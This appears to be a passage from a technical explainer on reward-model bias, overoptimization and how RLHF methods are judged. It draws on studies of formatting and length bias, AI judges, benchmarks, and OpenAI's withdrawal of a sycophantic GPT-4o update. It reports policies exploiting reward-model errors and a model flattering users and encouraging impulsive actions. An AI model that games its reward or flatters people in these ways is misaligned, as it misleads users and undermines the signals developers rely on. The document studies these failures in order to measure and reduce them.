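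People did not judge the edited pairs, so the only evidence about their preferences comes from the votes, which other differences between the responses may explain. Preferring a formatted response can also be reasonable, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. The problem arises when a reward model gives the same credit to a list that doesn't help the reader.

The "Sure" test doesn't measure confident tone or agreement with the user, which are harder to test this way because changing them usually changes what the response claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists confident but false answers as one form reward hacking may take. A reward model could also learn to favor agreement. If annotators tend to choose responses that support their own opinions, the model can lower its training loss by scoring agreement highly, whether or not the opinion is correct.

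### Bias from less than 1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They selected 71,600 response pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on the edited pairs.

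| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version favored | List version favored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because nothing else in the data counts against the feature and the two responses in each added pair differ only in that feature. The model can fit those pairs only by scoring the feature higher.

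The 57.5% for bold text suggests that filtering out the feature did not guarantee a neutral reward model either, but with 200 test pairs, that result is only about two standard errors above 50%.

Zhang and colleagues next tested how the bias affected the policy. They trained policies from a supervised version of Llama 3 8B, using a reward model whose data included 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. Offline DPO used one set of responses sampled from the starting policy. Iterative DPO used the same number of reward-model scores but split them across three rounds, each with new responses from the latest policy. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval 2.0 and are adjusted for length. GSM8K tests grade-school math.

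| Training | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

The methods that kept sampling new responses amplified the bias most. Once a policy uses more bold text, the reward model ranks the new responses that contain it higher, and the next update makes bold text even more common. After its first round, with a third of the data, iterative DPO already used both formats about as much as offline DPO did at the end.

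The same bias affects best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In a separate test with a starting model whose responses were more heavily formatted, selecting the highest-scoring of 256 responses instead of taking one raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### When the AI judge shares the bias

The win rates in that experiment tripled as the formatting spread, but the judge was GPT-4, which also favored bold text and lists. A win rate from a judge that shares the reward model's bias does not independently confirm the reward model's scores.

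A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that iterative DPO had changed only how often the policy uses bold text, from 0.4% to 26.9% of responses, and that a judge compares the new policy with the SFT model. If the two policies use bold text independently, only the new response has it in 26.8% of pairs and only the old response in 0.3%. The other 72.9% are ties. With GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold text, the new policy's win rate is

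0.268 × 0.895 + 0.003 × 0.105 + 0.729 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60.

The reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of the edited pairs, so the win rate computed from its scores would be about 59%. The AI judge would also show an improvement, but the win rate among people who don't care about bold text would be 50%.

The real policies also changed in other ways, and some of the gain in win rate may reflect better answers. Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings of the policies' answers. Scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, can't show whether the answers improved overall, because they rose for DPO and fell for PPO, and an assistant can become more useful without getting better at math.

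In one example from Zhang and colleagues, formatting alone reversed GPT-4's preference between two responses that correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 first preferred the second response, which had more rigorous notation. After the researchers put parts of the first response in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the calculation:

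1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses.
2. Set the length difference to zero and predict the preference again for each instruction.
3. Average these predictions.

Suppose a model's log-odds of winning on a typical instruction are 0.8, and the regression attributes 0.5 of this to its longer responses. Its predicted win rate is σ(0.8) = 69%, and its length-controlled win rate is σ(0.3) = 57%.

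*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced the length adjustment, compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up because their answers were often shorter. That would be expected if developers had tuned open models to the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

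The adjustment can also reverse a correct ranking. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared AlpacaEval's reference answers with answers that GPT-4 wrote in several styles. Although these are styles of one model, the arithmetic would be the same for two alignment methods.

| Style of answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
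| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% |

The quality-enhancement style has a raw win rate 4.4 points higher than the detailed style's, but a length-controlled win rate 4.8 points lower. Controlling for length lowers the log-odds of winning by about 0.88 for the quality-enhancement style and 0.49 for the detailed style. People ranked the two styles in the same order as the raw win rate, and for all three styles the raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled one was.

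*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* accounts for length bias by dividing a win rate into two components. Desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, does not depend on length. Information mass, the amount of information in a response, usually grows with length. Removing the whole effect of length therefore removes some useful information along with the padding.

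The paper instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. On that test, people gave the detailed style a win rate of 56.0% and the quality-enhancement style 58.9%. The AI judge's win rates were 55.4% and 57.8%, in the same order as the human ones and within about a point of them.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) identifies another weakness, which is that the regression needs both long and short responses from every model to estimate the effect of length. If a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, its estimated win rate at equal length is a guess, and AlpacaEval does not check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training made responses 1,883 characters longer on average, so the trained model's length-controlled win rate may be inaccurate. Prompting each model for some shorter and some longer answers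 could supply the missing data.

Length control also leaves other biases in place. In the bold-text experiment, win rates rose with the formatting even though they were length-controlled.

### What the remedies changed

Hong, Lee and colleagues tried to make the reward model more robust. They argue that Bradley–Terry training overfits by making the reward model's internal activations vary too much in size, which leads to extreme scores on new responses. They add a penalty to the loss equal to a weight λ times the square of the average score in each training batch. The penalty's gradient is the same for every score in the batch, so it can restrain an extreme score only through that score's effect on the average.

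They first tested the penalty with ArmoRM as the gold model. Gold scores leveled off in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. ArmoRM gives higher scores to bold text, so those gold scores could partly reflect formatting.

They then used larger reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Policy | Average response length | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
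|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports responses 40% shorter than the SFT model's and a win rate 7% higher than with the ordinary reward model, a relative gain equal to 0.61 percentage points. With 805 questions, a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one percentage point if each verdict is a full win or loss. The responses clearly became shorter without losing more often to the benchmark's reference answers, but the improvement in win rate could be noise, and no people judged the responses.

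Another approach corrects the scores after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average score of responses at each length and subtracts it. For example, if 100-word responses average 1.0 and 300-word responses average 2.0, a 100-word response that scores 1.5 is corrected to 0.5 and ranks above a 300-word response that scores 2.2, which is corrected to 0.2. The correction raised the performance of 33 reward models on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. It also brought their rankings of language models closer to GPT-4's evaluations and to human preferences. Policies trained with the corrected scores had a reported gain in length-controlled win rate, which an AI judge measures. Like length control, this method can subtract real quality if longer responses are better.

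Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to score format separately from quality. The two scores together predict the preference, and an additional loss trains one to correlate with the number of bold words or list items and the other not to, so that developers can discard the format score. The method reduced the preference for the bold version from 89.0% to 50.5% and for the list version from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy on RewardBench was about the same or better in all four categories.

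Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in every category. These results come from edited pairs and benchmark labels, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward model.

Ensembles combine several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores, so that a response needs a high score from every model. The edited pairs suggest this would help with emojis. FsfairX gave the version with an emoji the higher score in only 15% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic, another of the preference models tested, favored it in 97%, so using the lowest score would limit how much a policy could gain from adding emojis. But FsfairX, ArmoRM and Skywork-Critic each favored bold text at least 95% of the time, and no way of combining them would remove an error they share. These are inferences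 from the individual models' preferences, not results from training with an ensemble.

Retraining on current responses addresses the shift more directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an experiment without such retraining, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch on Atari games. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The language-model simulations in the previous section used a gold reward model to measure the benefit of repeated retraining.

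The new responses need new judgments, preferably from people. In the bold-text experiment, iterative DPO also collected new responses in every round, but the same biased reward model labeled them, and the bias grew.

Developers could also try to detect unfamiliar responses before trusting their scores. LeVine and colleagues tested an energy score, −log(exp r_1 + exp r_2), where r_1 and r_2 are the reward model's scores for the two responses. A high value is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. When they compared a pair of translated responses with a pair of English ones, the translated pair had the higher energy score 73% of the time. They knew which pairs were translated, so this test needed no judge.

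However, the method seems poorly suited to detecting overoptimization. The energy score is high when both reward scores are low, but an overoptimized response has a reward score that is too high, so the detector would tend to classify it as familiar. The energy score also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward scores.

A common remedy in DPO is to add a length correction to the training objective. Rafailov and colleagues tested one in their summarization experiments on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The correction raised length-adjusted win rates, but they still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the policy stayed close to that point, the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the correction does not remove overoptimization and might even make it worse,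 because length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

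## Comparing the verdicts of reward models, AI judges and people

A judge can catch an error in the training signal only if it doesn't make the same error. The table lists the usual judges, roughly from least to most independent of training.

| Judge | Errors it can share with the training signal |
|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | All of them, and training favors the responses it overrates |
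| A second reward model | Biases from the same preference data, annotators or pretrained model |
| An AI judge | A preference for the same length and formatting; sometimes the same AI model also labeled the training data |
| Human raters | The same guidelines and prompts, and the same difficulty in checking facts |
| Users after release | A liking for agreeable answers, especially if developers also train on user feedback |

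Two judges can agree that responses improved and still both exaggerate the gain. Suppose the quality of responses has a variance of 1, and two reward models each add an error with a variance of 1, half of which they share. Training raises the first model's average score by 2 points. If quality and the errors are normally distributed, quality rises by only 1 point. The second model's average score rises by 1.5 points because it includes the shared error, so comparing the two models reveals only half of the first model's exaggeration.

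### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

Meta's developers compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using reward models, AI judges and people. They used their latest reward models to choose among candidate versions, because this was fast and cheap, and had people evaluate only the major versions (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 1,586 on safety, 584 on helpfulness | Above 50% on both from the third RLHF version on, with a larger final lead than GPT-4 gave |
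| GPT-4 | The same | More than 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | About 4,000 on helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

The human win rate is 51.75% if ties count as half a win and 52.6% if they are left out. If each of the 4,000 prompts contributed one independent verdict, the first figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 50.5% to 53.0%, so people saw the two models as nearly equal.

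The lead therefore shrinks as the judges become more independent, as we would expect if shared errors contributed to it. But the human raters and GPT-4 judged responses to different prompts, and the human raters' prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. The validation prompts may also have been closer to what Llama 2-Chat was trained on. Having GPT-4 judge the responses that people had already rated would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the prompts.

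Meta's reward models predicted annotators' choices in held-out comparisons more accurately than GPT-4 did. The helpfulness model matched those choices 63.2% of the time and GPT-4 58.6%. For safety, the figures were 64.5% and 58.1%. But Meta had collected these comparisons using Llama 2-Chat's responses, so they don't test how fairly a judge compares Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. The helpfulness model's accuracy rose from 54.7% when annotators saw almost no difference between the responses to 80.7% when they found one significantly better.

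To check the reward models' scores, Touvron and colleagues also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale. The scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall. As a further safeguard, they used a more general reward model trained on public preference data. They report that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" between their measure and human preferences, and suggest that repeatedly updating the reward models may have prevented it.

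This is good evidence that higher scores went with better answers, but it doesn't rule out a bias in favor of Llama 2-Chat. If all the rated answers came from that model, the check could not have detected whether the reward models overrated them all by the same amount relative to ChatGPT's answers. The reward models could also have exaggerated the lead without any divergence, because human ratings can keep rising while the scores rise faster.

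The human verdicts had weaknesses too. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was toward the lower end for close contests such as this one. Human verdicts are also not independent of training if raters follow the rules that shaped the model. In a separate human evaluation of safety, raters applied content standards that the developers acknowledge were probably biased toward Llama 2-Chat.

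### PPO's low scores in the ORPO experiments

In the ORPO experiments with OPT models, only the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, while the PPO policies were trained with a 350-million-parameter one. Hong and colleagues suggest that PPO's low scores came from unstable training or a mismatch between the reward models. Scoring the responses with both models would help distinguish these causes.

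| Explanation | Score from the 350M training model | Score from the 1.3B evaluation model |
|---|---|---|
| Training failed to optimize the reward | Flat or lower | Flat or lower |
| The policy exploited errors in the training model | Much higher | Flat or lower |
| The two models differ only by ordinary random errors | Higher | Higher, but by less |

The paper reports only the last column, which is not enough to distinguish the first two explanations, but PPO's estimated win rates over the supervised baseline provide some evidence. From the smallest policy to the largest, these were 73%, 55% and 65% on HH-RLHF and 52%, 41% and 54% on UltraFeedback. Within each dataset, all three policies were trained and scored with the same two reward models, so a fixed mismatch does not by itself explain why the mid-sized policy did worst. Problems in individual training runs seem more likely, although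 policies of different sizes might also exploit different errors.

Unequal tuning is another possibility. Hong and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) and ORPO for ten, and in both cases kept the version with the lowest validation loss. For DPO, that version usually came from the first or second epoch. They list one group of settings for PPO and describe no similar selection, so PPO may have trained for too long or too briefly. The PPO settings also include minimum and maximum output lengths (128 and 512 tokens on UltraFeedback), which could have disrupted how the policy learned to end its responses.

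Some loss between the two reward models is normal. If their scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an ideally tilted policy that wins a share w of comparisons under the training model should win

Φ(ρ·Φ⁻¹(w))

under the other, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With w = 80% and ρ = 0.5, this is 66%. A drop from 80% to 66% would therefore need no special explanation, but a drop below 50% would.

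Scoring every method's responses with both models would have taken little effort and shown whether the ranking depended on the choice of model. If PPO also came last under the smaller model, the mismatch could not be the main cause. If the two rankings differed, people would still have to judge the responses, since the larger model isn't necessarily right.

### Do benchmarks predict which reward model trains best?

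Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, the share of response pairs for which it picks the response labeled as better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to find out whether such measures predict results after training, and tested it with human votes.

PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 choices that 6,120 people made between responses from 20 language models on Chatbot Arena. The second contains 2,555 prompts that test general knowledge, math, science, coding and following instructions. Each prompt has 32 responses, which software can check for correctness.

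LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes the training experiment, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each selected preferred responses from these, and DPO trained a separate policy on each model's selections. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models in 12,190 blind votes, about 2,000 per policy.

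For each reward model, the table shows three benchmark results and the Arena Score, a Bradley–Terry rating, of the policy trained with it. Accuracy is the share of human choices that the reward model matched on difficult prompts. Ranking agreement is the Spearman rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the reward model's and humans' rankings of the 20 language models on those prompts. Correctness is how often the reward model preferred a correct response to an incorrect one.

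| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking agreement | Correctness | Arena Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 93.2 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 90.5 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 76.1 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 69.0 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 89.2 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 88.1 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 95.5 | 56% | 1173 |
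| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 76.4 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 86.0 | 61% | 1172 |

The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored clearly higher, and another four scored slightly lower, by margins too small to distinguish from zero. The best policy beat the unmodified model by 38 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55% on Chatbot Arena's scale.

Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the Arena Score best, while ranking agreement barely predicted it. The correlations with the Arena Score, calculated from the table, are 0.71 for accuracy, 0.60 for correctness and −0.05 for ranking agreement. Skywork 27B, for example, ranked the 20 language models almost as people did but was the least accurate at choosing between two responses, which is what DPO needed it to do. A reward model can therefore be suitable for comparing finished policies but poor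 for training them.

These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only nine reward models. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.08 to 0.93 for accuracy and −0.69 to 0.63 for ranking agreement. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method, and the votes came from the same site as the human part of the benchmark. Voters elsewhere might prefer different qualities.

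LMArena also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average performance did, plausibly because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Combining categories this way raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. But LMArena compared many metrics and combinations, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate for the same reason that the top score in best-of-n is.

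RewardBench, an older benchmark, did worse. Frick and colleagues report that, among top reward models, its scores correlated negatively with human preference for the policies trained with those models. A higher RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will produce a better policy.

The experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* had no human votes but covered both best-of-n and PPO. They used ten reward models built on Llama 3 8B, whose training data had different shares of randomly reversed labels. Each one in turn served as the gold model, with the others as proxies. The result of interest was policy regret, the loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the gold model. The paper estimates it with the ratio

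(gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold model).

A ratio of 1 means no loss. The Spearman correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the outcome, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

The relationship would be much tighter if proxies differed from the gold model only by random error. If gold scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, accuracy on random pairs is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores, and the share of the gain that carries over, in points, is ρ². Accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% then give shares of 35%, 50% and 65%. The measured results included outliers far from this nearly straight line. Among proxies with roughly 70% to 80% accuracy, gold scores hardly fell under one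 gold model but fell noticeably under another.

Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error had almost no correlation with the outcome. Accuracy on math prompts predicted the outcome on math prompts for best-of-n (0.61) but hardly for PPO (0.15), perhaps because PPO changes one policy for all kinds of prompts at once. All ten reward models had the same origin, so they probably resembled each other more than they resembled people, and accuracy may predict human preference less well than it predicted the outcome here.

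*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to best-of-n, in which a reward model passes an item only if it scores the best response above every listed alternative. GPT-4o passed 63.9% of these items for helpfulness, compared with 81.5% when it only had to choose the better of two responses. Zhou and colleagues report that RMB's rankings of reward models correlate better than RewardBench's with best-of-n results on several other benchmarks.

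That finding may not extend to training. Of the five reward models that appear in both the table and RMB, Skywork 8B has the highest overall RMB score, but the policy trained with it did no better than the original Llama model. GPT-4 also supplied RMB's labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 75% of a sample of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model can therefore score well partly by matching GPT-4's errors.

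### When users liked a worse model

Users are usually the judges most independent of the developer, but not when their reactions become part of the reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

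OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. None of the release evaluations measured it. OpenAI chose to follow the positive user results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

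The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also measured these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Users can reward an answer for agreeing with them, so the tests had the same weakness as the training signal.

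OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It published no figures and had changed several things at once, so the account doesn't prove that the new reward caused the problem, but it does show that a measured user preference can be misleading. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

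Pairwise votes are a proxy in the same sense. A vote records which answer someone likes after reading both, often without checking the facts or acting on the advice. Suppose votes reflect a score that correlates at 0.6 with how much an answer later helps. Under the same normal assumptions as before, a policy that wins 70% of votes would give the more helpful answer only 62% of the time. Stronger optimization could do harm if some bad answers are especially pleasing, like the overrated poor response in Gans's example.

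After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Expert testers can then stop a release over a problem that no existing metric measures.

### An evaluation plan for one new method

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new method, M, which trains with a reward model, is better than DPO. Both methods start from the same supervised baseline and use the same preference data. The team tunes both with equal effort and trains each with three random seeds.

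1. Before training, people rate three baseline responses to each of 100 prompts. The team calculates the correlation between these ratings and the training reward model's scores within each prompt, and uses it to forecast the human win rate. If the correlation is 0.4 and M later wins 85% of comparisons with the baseline under the training model, the forecast is 66%.

2. During training, the team saves versions of both policies at several KL divergences from the baseline, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Since methods can spend divergence on changes that don't affect quality, the team plots the whole curve for each method and does not rely on one matched point.

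3. Two reward models score four responses per prompt from every saved version. One is the training model, and the other has a different pretrained base and different preference data. The team reports the average difference per prompt, the win rate and the 5th percentile.

4. The team chooses one version of each policy on a separate set of prompts, using the second reward model and a small human comparison. The final test prompts play no part in this choice.

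5. An AI judge and human raters compare all three pairs among M, DPO and the baseline. The AI judge sees both orders, and the raters don't know which policy wrote which response. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 verdicts that aren't ties. If 30% are ties, that means about 1,120 prompts, so the team uses 1,200 for each pair. One rater per prompt is enough for most of them, with three raters on 200 prompts to measure agreement.

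6. Experts check M's and DPO's answers to 200 prompts where a mistake could do damage. They count errors and don't choose a favorite. Even if they find no serious failures in M's answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a medical service would need a larger test.

7. If M passes, the team releases it to a small group and measures delayed outcomes, such as whether generated code still works a week later. Expert testers can stop the release.

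The final comparisons might give these hypothetical win rates:

| Judge | M over baseline | M over DPO | DPO over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 85% | 64% | 76% |
| Second reward model | 72% | 56% | 67% |
| AI judge | 70% | 60% | 61% |
| Human raters | 62% | 50% | 62% |

M improves on the baseline by nearly as much as forecast, but people see no advantage over DPO. With 1,200 prompts and 30% ties, the 95% confidence interval for the human win rate over DPO is about 47.6% to 52.4%. The AI judge's 60% is well outside that interval, so the team should check whether M's responses are longer or more heavily formatted than DPO's.

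Before seeing any results, the team also writes down which patterns would count against a real gain from M.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training reward model's scores rise, but the second model's don't | M exploits errors in the training model, unless people find that the second model is the one at fault |
| Both reward models and the AI judge favor M, but people don't | The automated judges share a bias |
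| M beats DPO but not the baseline | The DPO run made the baseline worse |
| M leads only at divergences that DPO never reached | M was optimized further, and DPO might do as well with more training |
| Scores keep rising in later versions, but the human win rate falls | Overoptimization; an earlier version may still be a real gain |
| M's lead disappears among responses of similar length and format | People or AI judges were responding to presentation |
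| Only one of the three seeds beats DPO | Chance variation between training runs |
| Raters prefer M, but experts find more errors in its answers | M has become more persuasive or agreeable without becoming more reliable |
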